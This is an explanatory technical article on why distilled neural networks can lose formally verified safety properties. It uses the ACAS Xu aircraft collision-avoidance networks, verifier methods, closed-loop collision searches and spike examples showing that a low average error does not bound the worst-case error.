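# Safety properties in knowledge distillation: why compressed networks lose them and how they can be preserved

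## What are distillation, a safety property and a proof that a network has one?

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a system that already does the task, the teacher. The teacher is usually a larger network, but it can also be a lookup table or a conventional controller. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the speeds of two aircraft, passes them through a sequence of layers and outputs another list, often a score for each possible answer. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the values before it and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a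 loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. In distillation, the desired outputs come from the teacher.

Developers distill networks mostly to reduce the time and hardware needed to run them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that training can use a huge amount of computation and need not happen in real time, while a product with many users has strict limits on delay and hardware. The same limits apply on phones and embedded computers. In *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2024) worked with BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, and with students that had 67 million and 14.5 million.

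Distillation is one of several ways to compress a network. Two others, pruning and quantization, alter the original network. Pruning deletes weights or neurons that contribute little to the output. Quantization stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, in the extreme case leaving only the values +1 and −1. A distilled student can have a completely different architecture from its teacher, so their parts need not correspond, and the only link between them is the outputs compared during training.

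### The distillation loss

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities q:

q_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The number T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at T = 1, and of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 5. The flattened probabilities are the teacher's soft targets. They carry more information than a bare label because they show which wrong answers the teacher ranks as nearly right. In an example from Hinton and his co-authors, a network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one.

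The standard loss adds a term for the soft targets to a term for the true labels:

L = T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + λ · H(y, q(1)), where H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

p(T) is the teacher's softened probabilities, q is the student's, y is the true label (1 for the right class and 0 for the rest) and λ is the weight on the labels. The cross-entropy H is smallest when its two arguments agree. The gradients from the soft targets, which steer the training, shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps a change of temperature from also changing the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the soft targets. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), which applies distillation to pedestrian detection, uses the same sum without the T² factor.

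The soft term moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. It constrains the differences between logits but not their common level, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. At low temperatures it also gives little weight to logits far below the average. The label term raises the probability of the correct answer whatever the teacher's output, so the two terms conflict where the teacher is wrong.

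A controller outputs quantities such as a steering angle or an acceleration, and there is no softmax to match. The usual loss is then the mean squared error between the student s and the teacher t over N training inputs:

L = (1/N) Σ_n ‖s(x_n) − t(x_n)‖²

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distils networks with numerical outputs in this way, using only the teacher's outputs as targets. The squared error does constrain the level of each output. The two forms are also closely related. Hinton and colleagues showed that at high temperature, with logits centred on zero, the soft-target loss reduces to the squared difference between the logits. Vengertsev and Sherman use this squared difference directly and combine it with a loss on the labels.

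Both losses are totals or averages over the training inputs. A small average still allows a large error on a single input. For example, a mean squared error of 0.01 over 10,000 inputs could come from an error of 10 on one input and none on the others. Neither loss directly constrains errors on inputs outside the training set.

### Safety properties

A safety property is a rule with two parts, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as an implication. For a network f, an input set X and an output set Y:

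if x ∈ X, then f(x) ∈ Y

The rule covers every point of X, and X normally contains infinitely many. It places no demand on the network anywhere else.

For a controller, the condition may be a bound on one output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked such a rule on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from an intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. (In this system the lowest score wins, so the rule keeps the score for flying on undisturbed from becoming poor when the other aircraft is far off and slow.)

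For a classifier, the condition is usually that one score stays above another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot example from that year's edition of the field's annual contest. A small network takes a sentence encoded as 30 numbers and classifies whether it belongs to a target class, for instance questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers took a sentence from that class, generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property requires the target class to have the higher score at every point in the box, including all the points that don't correspond to any generated sentence.

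Robustness is a property of the same form in which the region is a small ball around one input x₀:

if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then f gives x the same answer as x₀

Local robustness requires a network's answer to stay the same when its input changes slightly, even if that answer is wrong. Katz and colleagues tested this at five arbitrary inputs of one aircraft network. At two of them, they found that shifting every input value by up to 0.05 could change the network's advice, and they proved that shifts of up to 0.025 could not.

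How far an output can move inside such a ball depends on the network's Lipschitz constant. This is a number K such that, for any two inputs x and x′ in the region,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

If K is 4, two inputs that lie 0.01 apart have outputs at most 0.04 apart. A finite number of evaluations can then bound the output over a whole region, because K limits how much the output can change between the evaluated points. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses this continuity to compute output ranges. Finding a valid K that is small enough to be useful is difficult.

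### One evaluation and a system over time

All of these rules concern a single evaluation of the network, with one input and one output. Engineers call them open-loop properties. Passengers and pilots usually care about closed-loop properties, which describe the whole system as it runs, with each output changing the physical situation and therefore the next input.

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, a network sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4 × v, where v is the following car's speed. At the starting speed of about 30, the required gap is about 52, and the cars begin between 79 and 100 apart. Whether the gap stays large enough depends on about fifty consecutive outputs and on both cars' equations of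 motion, so no single output can satisfy or break the rule. Another benchmark in the report, a simple steered vehicle, has a controller trained by what amounts to distillation from a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the vehicle.

A network can meet the open-loop rules, commanding a turn whenever one is required, and still steer the aircraft into a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives two reasons: an open-loop rule leaves out how the aircraft responds to a turn command, and the network runs continuously, so it may change its advice a moment later. A closed-loop proof has to include a model of the physical system, and it holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice instantly and the intruder flew straight.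 They chose these favourable conditions because a system that fails under them cannot be safe under harder ones.

### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds on the whole region. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input inside the region whose output breaks the condition. "Undecided" means that the method was too coarse to decide or ran out of time. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the program reports that it does. A complete verifier always reaches a decision, given enough time, and never reports a violation that does not exist.

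Of the two definite answers, a counterexample is easier for an outsider to confirm, because anyone can run the network once on the given input. Trust in a claim of proof depends on the verifier being correct. The contest therefore awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and its organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

Complete search works because a ReLU has only two states, active when it passes its value through and inactive when it outputs zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide whether any input that produces those states breaks the property. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Their program, Reluplex, avoids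 most of these combinations by splitting a ReLU into its two states only when it has to. They tested it on the 45 aircraft networks, which have only 300 ReLUs each. It proved the 1,500 bound for 41 of them, in an average of about 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. It computes a guaranteed lower and upper limit for every neuron over the whole input region at once. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum by using the upper limit of each incoming value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each with a negative weight. For the lower limit, it does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero, and the next layer starts from the new intervals. If the final interval lies inside the permitted range, the property holds.

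These bounds are safe but often too wide. Interval arithmetic treats two neurons that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently, so it allows combinations of values that never occur. The excess width tends to grow from layer to layer. If the final interval crosses the permitted limit, the property may be false, or the bounds may be too wide.

Linear bound propagation keeps more of the dependence. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the version known as CROWN. It first uses intervals to find the ReLUs that are certain to stay active or inactive over the region, and it treats those exactly. It encloses each remaining ReLU between two straight lines, one above and one below. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its linear bounds until the output lies between two linear functions of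 the original input, whose extremes over a box are easy to compute. To check that one score stays above another, it is enough to add a last layer that subtracts the two, so that the program bounds the difference directly. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares the methods' running times. Bound propagation takes time proportional to the number of weights, multiplied by a fixed number of passes. In the worst case, complete search doubles that time for every ReLU whose state remains undecided, so twenty undecided ReLUs can require about a million cases. The strongest tools combine the methods. They compute bounds, discard every case that the bounds settle, split the rest and repeat. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best entrants of 2025 had converged on this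 design, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that tools based on bound propagation have won every recent edition of the contest.

One entrant, SobolBox, evaluated the network at well-spread points, refined the most extreme results and reported that a property held if it found no violation. Its author describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound: sampling can miss a violation and so doesn't prove the property, even on networks small enough for a proof. The organisers counted 55 of SobolBox's answers as wrong or without a valid counterexample, and 437 when they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth. The winning tool had none under either count.

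Most verifiers compute with rounded numbers, so their proofs hold only up to rounding error, and the organisers of the 2025 verification contest found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Network size is a larger obstacle. Shriver and colleagues tried to verify DAVE-2, a network of 82,669 neurons that computes steering angles from camera images, but a leading verifier of the time ran for an average of 20,000 seconds per property and returned "undecided". They therefore distilled DAVE-2 into smaller networks that a verifier could handle. One with 161 neurons took 30 seconds per property to verify but had a mean squared error of 0.062 against the original, while one with 74,045 neurons took 5,000 seconds and had an error of 0.008. Verifiers have improved a lot since 2019, but the vision transformers in the 2025 contest, a modern type of image network,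 still had fewer than 80,000 weights each.

### What carries over from teacher to student

Suppose someone has proved a safety property of the teacher: t(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Training then produces a student that has a small distillation loss and agrees closely with the teacher on fresh test data. Does s(x) also lie in Y for every x in X?

Vengertsev and Sherman studied a model's confidence, the probability that it gives to its chosen class. The softmax at temperature 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so probabilities cannot differ by more than the logits behind them. If the squared logit differences add up to no more than β over M training inputs, the root-mean-square gap in confidence between student and teacher is therefore at most √(β/M), counting only the inputs on which the two choose the same class. A small loss thus guarantees a small average gap over a finite list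 of inputs, but a safety property must hold at every point of a region.

Students can also reproduce a teacher's behaviour well beyond the examples they trained on. Hinton and colleagues distilled a recogniser of handwritten digits and left every 3 out of the student's training set. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly, and raising its built-in bias towards answering "3" increased this to 996. This is impressive generalisation, but the 14 remaining errors mean that the student still violates the rule "every 3 must receive the answer 3".

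Shriver and colleagues state that distillation does not guarantee that the two networks compute the same function, so they verify the student after training it. The distillation loss does not guarantee the two conditions needed to reuse the teacher's proof instead: a limit on the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs at every point of X, and teacher outputs far enough inside Y that this difference cannot put the student's outputs outside it.

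## What went wrong when an aircraft collision-avoidance table was compressed into networks?

The 45 aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex are students whose teacher is a lookup table. The table comes from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new family of collision-avoidance systems. Once a second, the system takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). "Clear of conflict" places no restriction on how the aircraft flies.

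### From 2 GB to 3 MB

The table's designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads to new situations with known probabilities. They then computed a score for every advisory in every situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation (τ) and the previous advisory. Including the previous advisory helps keep the advice consistent from one second to the next.

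The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version 180 times smaller, made by dropping entries where the scores change smoothly. That version still stores five scores for each of 120 million situations and needs over 2 GB. They estimated that older certified avionics could hold a representation of less than 120 MB, and certifying newer hardware is slow and expensive.

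*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, had already looked at ways to compress the table. The 2018 paper compares several methods. Linear regression had a root-mean-square error of 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it did little better than predicting the average score. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table's in more than 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 MB.

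The usual squared-error loss worked poorly because in many situations the best two advisories have nearly the same score, and a small error can reverse their order. Suppose the table gives 10.0 to a left turn and 9.8 to a right turn, with the higher score winning. A student network that outputs 9.85 and 9.95 has a squared error of only 0.0225 on each score, but it turns the aircraft the other way. Cross-entropy would preserve the winner but lose the scores. The system needs the scores because, to allow for imprecise sensors, it averages each advisory's score over several weighted guesses at the true situation before it chooses.

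Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric squared error. With s for the student's scores and t for the table's, it has the form

L = Σ_a w_a · (s_a − t_a)²

The weight w_a is normally 1. It rises to a larger factor c if a is one of the four inferior advisories and the student scores it too high, and to 4c if a is the best advisory and the student scores it too low. The extra factor of 4 compensates for there being four inferior advisories for each best one. The loss still penalises every mismatch in score, but it favours errors that preserve the table's ranking. The student kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories with the plain squared error and 90–94% with the asymmetric version.

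A single large network took too long to run, so the developers split the task among 45 small ones, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs five scores. Together the networks need less than 3 MB. In this final version, the signs of the scores are reversed, so the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

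In simulations of millions of encounters with sensor noise, the compression seemed to work. The networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothness, since a network varies continuously between grid points while the table jumps from one to the next.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) later compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables state by state, with less favorable results. Where the table's advisory was clear of conflict, the networks agreed with it in 92–99% of states, but where the advisory was a turn, they agreed in only 57–70%. Compression may not explain the whole gap, because the networks learned from a different table, with 120 million states rather than about 90 million. Each network also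 handles a single value of τ, while each table in the comparison covers ten. Still, lower agreement on turns makes sense, because clear-of-conflict states fill large uniform regions that are easy to learn, while turns occupy narrow regions with complicated borders.

### Ten rules for the networks

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy and used Reluplex to check them. Some properties apply to nearly all the networks and others to just one.

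| Property | Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same situations: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder close, directly ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | All proved |
| 4 | Intruder close, directly ahead and flying away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | All proved |
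| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved |
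| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

Reluplex checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 undecided. Many of the proofs cover only a narrow range of inputs. Property 3, for example, applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. Reluplex could not finish checking property 7, which covers its network's entire input range.

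Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 violations of property 2 later proved acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so if that was a turn, they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. All the networks tested on this property are for situations where the previous advisory was a turn, so on this reading the property was at fault. The explanation is slightly incomplete, because it accounts for clear of conflict ranking behind the previous advisory but not behind all four turns, as it does in the counterexamples.

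Property 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. On the counterexample, the network disagrees with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 8 is the only one of the ten for which Katz and colleagues report what the table does, so it is the only violation they can trace to the compression.

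A network can break a safety rule by shifting the border between two advisories even slightly. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, using a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They distilled its table into nine networks and looked for cases where a network gave an advisory that no later change of advice could be guaranteed to make safe, even though a better advisory existed. Reluplex found 3,957 such counterexamples in 42,032 queries, many of them on the border between two advisories. In one case, the region where climbing is unsafe touches the region where descending is unsafe at a single point, so the network has to switch advisories exactly there, and a small error in its border caused a violation. The researchers concluded that no network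 could meet such a strict requirement and proposed a looser one. They give no matching count for the table, so some of the counterexamples may reflect faults in the original policy.

### Searching backwards from a collision

These rules don't establish whether the aircraft will collide. Bak and Tran studied that question directly, under the ideal conditions described earlier. They also held both speeds constant and treated "clear of conflict" as an instruction to fly straight. They defined a collision as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally when τ is zero. Each encounter begins with the intruder more than 60,760 feet away, outside the system's range.

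Nearly all encounters simulated forwards from random starting points end safely, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions instead. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were level with each other or closing vertically. For each set, they used the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. They then repeated the process, going back one second at a time. The aircraft cannot reach that collision if no earlier states remain, but they can if the remaining states lead back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

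A network cannot be run on every state in a continuous set, so Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before the network received it. Their first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. They call this a quantized system, although they rounded only the inputs, not the network's weights. Rounding might have caused any collision in the quantized system, so they replayed each one on the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

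The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the first ones also occurred with the original networks. In one, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is so slow that the intruder hits it anyway. In another, which worried Bak and Tran more, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the networks order a turn that takes the aircraft back into it. The two would not have collided without the system. Simulation studies often judge such a system by comparing the number of near collisions with and without it, and a good result on that measure can hide collisions that the system causes.

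Since many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried restricting the aircraft's own speed. They proved the quantized system safe between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only if the aircraft flies with the rounding step in place. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range. Restricting the intruder to low speeds didn't rule out collisions. In one, the intruder flew at only 390.1 feet per second and the collision took 159 seconds to unfold.

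Random simulation would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the number used in earlier assessments of the networks, but without sensor noise and with starting conditions spread evenly over the whole operating range. Batches with both aircraft at the same altitude averaged 17.07 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. Batches with the aircraft closing vertically averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million. These are not estimates of accident rates, because real traffic is not spread evenly. The simulations also missed the more surprising failures. In level flight, all the simulated collisions occurred with the own aircraft flying at 452.3 feet per second or less, but the backward search found one at 881.6.

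### Proofs for parts of the operating range

Other researchers have obtained closed-loop proofs by working forwards. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that simulations cover only finitely many encounters. Their method tracks every state that the aircraft could reach, and may include some that they could not. If none of these states is a collision, the system is safe under the assumed equations of motion. Bak and Tran describe one forward proof that took 227 hours of processor time, even for a simplified horizontal system with smaller networks and fixed speeds. Their own method proved the quantized ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute.

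In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the original ACAS Xu networks without rounding the inputs, and checked for collisions at every instant, including between the once-a-second advisories. They fixed the aircraft's own speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, put both at the same altitude, and assumed the sensors would detect the intruder from 8,000 feet away. After 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states, but for only about 75% of those in which the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The proof may have failed for the remaining states only because the method overestimated which states were reachable.

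Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, set up ten encounters, including a head-on approach and two tail chases, and verified that the aircraft stayed safe in all ten. Each proof covers only a small set of starting positions around one encounter. These proofs don't contradict the collisions Bak and Tran found, because the networks are meant to operate over a much wider range of speeds and positions. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, later proposed the closed-loop problem as a standard benchmark for verifiers.

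### Would the table have collided too?

Bak and Tran tested only the networks. Compression caused a collision only if the table would have avoided it in the same encounter, and it might not have. The designers optimised the table for low expected cost under a probabilistic model, which also penalised unnecessary alerts. This makes collisions rare in the model but not impossible.

Some of the collisions offer clues about whether the fault lies in the table or the networks, though the tail chase does not. For the slow aircraft that turns too late, Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. Either change would alter something the networks inherited from the table, so the table may well fail here too. In the 159-second collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180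 to +180 degrees. These two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. If the table has the same scores at both ends, as the geometry suggests it should, the network introduced this failure.

One study, *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, applied the same closed-loop analysis to both a table and its students. Irfan, Julian and colleagues took the 2 GB table from a prototype of ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones, and distilled it into 50 networks with the same kind of asymmetric loss. The networks matched the table's advisory in 94.4% of states. The researchers then divided the possible situations into 34.6 million cells and worked forwards from distant intruders, recording every cell that the aircraft could reach.

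With both aircraft turning at exactly the expected rates, the analysis guaranteed a separation of at least 1,000 feet with the networks and 781 feet with the table. When the turn rates could vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separations fell to about 819 and 410 feet, so the table no longer met the 500-foot limit. At 0.2 degrees per second, neither met it. For intruders already at the same altitude, the table had a slightly larger margin than the networks when turn rates were exact (2,756 feet against 2,601), but the networks did better in every test where the rates could vary. In every test where the researchers could prove the table safe, they could also prove the networks safe.

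This is the best evidence that a student can differ from its teacher in one state out of eighteen and still be at least as safe, perhaps because the aircraft gets new advice every second and can recover from a bad turn. It doesn't show that the ACAS Xu networks are safe, because Irfan and colleagues fixed the drone's speed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142, while most of the collisions in Bak and Tran's random simulations had a slow aircraft facing a much faster intruder. It also doesn't show that the table is unsafe, since a proof can fail because the cells are too coarse.

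Researchers' other knowledge of the original tables is patchy. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues developed formal conditions under which the advice of a related system for vertical manoeuvres is safe, and Julian and colleagues adapted those conditions for their climb-and-descend networks. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, describes a program that searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. Such a search can expose weaknesses in a table but cannot prove that the table has none.

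Boniol and colleagues avoid the problem by compressing the tables exactly. They convert each table into binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input and store any repeated pattern of tests only once. One table of nearly 90 million states became a diagram with 483,638 nodes that gives the table's advisory in every state. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, so they cannot average them over uncertain sensor readings as the original system does. Hybrid designs, which keep parts of the table for regions where a network is unreliable, give up some of the compression instead. The diagrams also let engineers check rules like those of Katz and colleagues on the tables, with an exact counterexample wherever a rule fails. Engineers could also compare the table and the networks in closed loop, because Bak and Tran's backward search only has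 to run the controller on a finite list of states. The same program could trace collisions back through the table and show which ones the networks introduced.

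## Why does a close match on data leave the property unprotected?

A distillation loss only averages error over the training inputs, so a student with a low loss can still violate the property where those inputs are sparse or where the teacher comes close to the limit.

The training data may contain few or no inputs from the region the property covers. For example, Katz and colleagues' rule about a close intruder directly ahead covers 300 feet of a distance range of more than 60,000 feet. If a developer sampled distances uniformly, fewer than one training input in 200 would fall within those 300 feet, and the rule's limits on direction and speed would reduce that share further. A small region also contributes little to the average error. If it holds 0.1% of the training inputs, an error of 1 on each adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error, and training may reduce the average more by improving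 the fit elsewhere.

The size of error that breaks the property depends on the teacher's margin, which is the distance between its output and the limit. If the limit is 1 and the teacher outputs 0.9, the student's output must be more than 0.1 too high to break the property. If the teacher outputs 0.999, an error of 0.002 is enough, which is a squared error of only 0.000004. On the border between two aircraft advisories the margin is zero, so even a tiny error can change the advisory.

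### A spike on a flat teacher

Suppose the teacher takes one input x between 0 and 1 and always outputs 0.9, and the property requires an output of at most 1. The student also outputs 0.9, except on a stretch of length 0.001 that begins at some point a. There its output climbs in a straight line to 1.2 and falls back again. Three ReLU units are enough to build this student. With r(z) = max(0, z),

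s(x) = 0.9 + 600 · r(x − a) − 1,200 · r(x − a − 0.0005) + 600 · r(x − a − 0.001)

The first unit starts the climb, the second turns it into a descent, and the third makes the output flat again.

The mean squared error over the interval is the height squared times the base, divided by three, or 0.3² × 0.001 / 3 = 0.00003. The mean absolute error is 0.00015. The uniform error, meaning the largest difference anywhere in the interval, is 0.3, which is 2,000 times the mean absolute error and three times the teacher's margin.

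The loss during training could be lower still, because it is computed only on the training inputs. If a developer draws 1,000 of them at random, the chance that all of them miss the base of the spike is 37%. The distillation loss is then exactly zero, so further training on those inputs won't correct the mismatch at the spike.

Random testing can miss the violation too. The student breaks the rule only where the spike is higher than 0.1. This stretch covers two-thirds of the spike's base and is about 0.00067 wide. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is (1 − 0.00067)^1,000, or about 51%. It takes about 6,900 tests to have a 99% chance of hitting it at least once.

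If a student passes 1,000 random tests without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than 0.3% of the test distribution, which is a weaker claim than saying there are none. The student with the spike meets this bound, and for some products that would be good enough. But the bound holds only while the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the tests. An attacker looking for the spike doesn't choose inputs at random, and an aircraft's next position isn't a random draw either, because it depends on the aircraft's own manoeuvres.

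With a single input, about 1,500 evenly spaced tests would be sure to hit a violating stretch 0.00067 wide. If the network had five inputs, like the aircraft networks, and the violating region were that narrow in each, the same spacing would require 1,500⁵ tests, or about 7.6 million billion. The developer would also have to know in advance how narrow a violation could be.

### The part played by slope

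The spike has a slope of 600, while the teacher's slope is zero. A high, narrow error is only possible if the difference between student and teacher can change quickly. Suppose that K is a Lipschitz constant of this difference. An error of height h then cannot vanish immediately on either side, so it spreads over a base of at least 2h/K and adds at least 2h³/(3K) to the mean squared error (MSE). Turning this around gives a limit on the height:

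h ≤ (3K · MSE / 2)^(1/3)

For K = 600 and a mean squared error of 0.00003, the limit on the peak error is 0.3, so the triangular spike is the worst case. For K = 6 and the same mean squared error, the limit is 0.065, or 0.081 at the ends of the interval, where the error falls away on only one side. Both are smaller than the margin of 0.1, so the student would be safe.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) use a general form of this relation, the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality, in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*. For an error with d inputs whose slope stays below K, the inequality limits the largest error to a multiple of K^(d/(d+2)) · MSE^(1/(d+2)), where MSE is the mean squared error. Halving this limit without reducing K requires dividing the MSE by 2^(d+2), which is 8 for one input, 128 for five and 131,072 for fifteen. With many inputs,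 even a very small MSE therefore puts only a weak limit on the largest error.

*Mind the spikes* (2023) proves that trained networks can have such steep spikes and still have a low average error. When the input dimension is fixed, a model that fits noisy training data exactly can still predict well on average if, and only if, its derivatives are large enough. It then passes through each noisy label in a narrow spike and returns quickly to the underlying curve. A teacher's outputs contain no random noise, so a student is less likely to form such spikes. The three-ReLU example shows that a steep spike is compatible with a low loss, but training might rarely produce one so extreme.

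### How many samples would rule out a spike?

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, prove a limit on what sampling can achieve, however much data is used and however well it is chosen. They consider a class of functions that includes every ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of weights (at least three), a width of up to 3d, and an ℓ^q norm of at most c for the weights in each layer. For q = ∞ this norm is the largest absolute weight, and for q = 2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

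Suppose that some method can take m point samples of any function in the class and return an approximation that is within ε of the function at every point of the unit cube. Then

m ≥ (Ω / (32d))^d · ε^(−d)

where

Ω = c^L · d^(1 − 2/q) / (8 · 3^(2/q)) if q ≤ 2

Ω = c^L · (3d)^((L−1)(1 − 2/q)) / 48 if q ≥ 2

When c is greater than 1, the required number of samples grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the depth. In their numerical example, no weight exceeds c in size and ε is 1/1024, which simplifies the formula to

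m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

For 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2, this comes to about 10^160 samples. Berner and colleagues point out that this is more than the number of atoms in the universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80.

The proof uses a spike with several inputs. If the cube is divided into more cells than there are samples, at least one cell contains no sample. The class includes a network that outputs zero everywhere except for a spike inside that cell. The network computes one triangular hat for each of the d inputs, adds the hats, subtracts d − 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is positive only where every hat is near its top. A method that has received zero at every sample cannot distinguish this network from one that outputs zero everywhere, so its approximation is wrong by at least half the height of the spike for one of the two.

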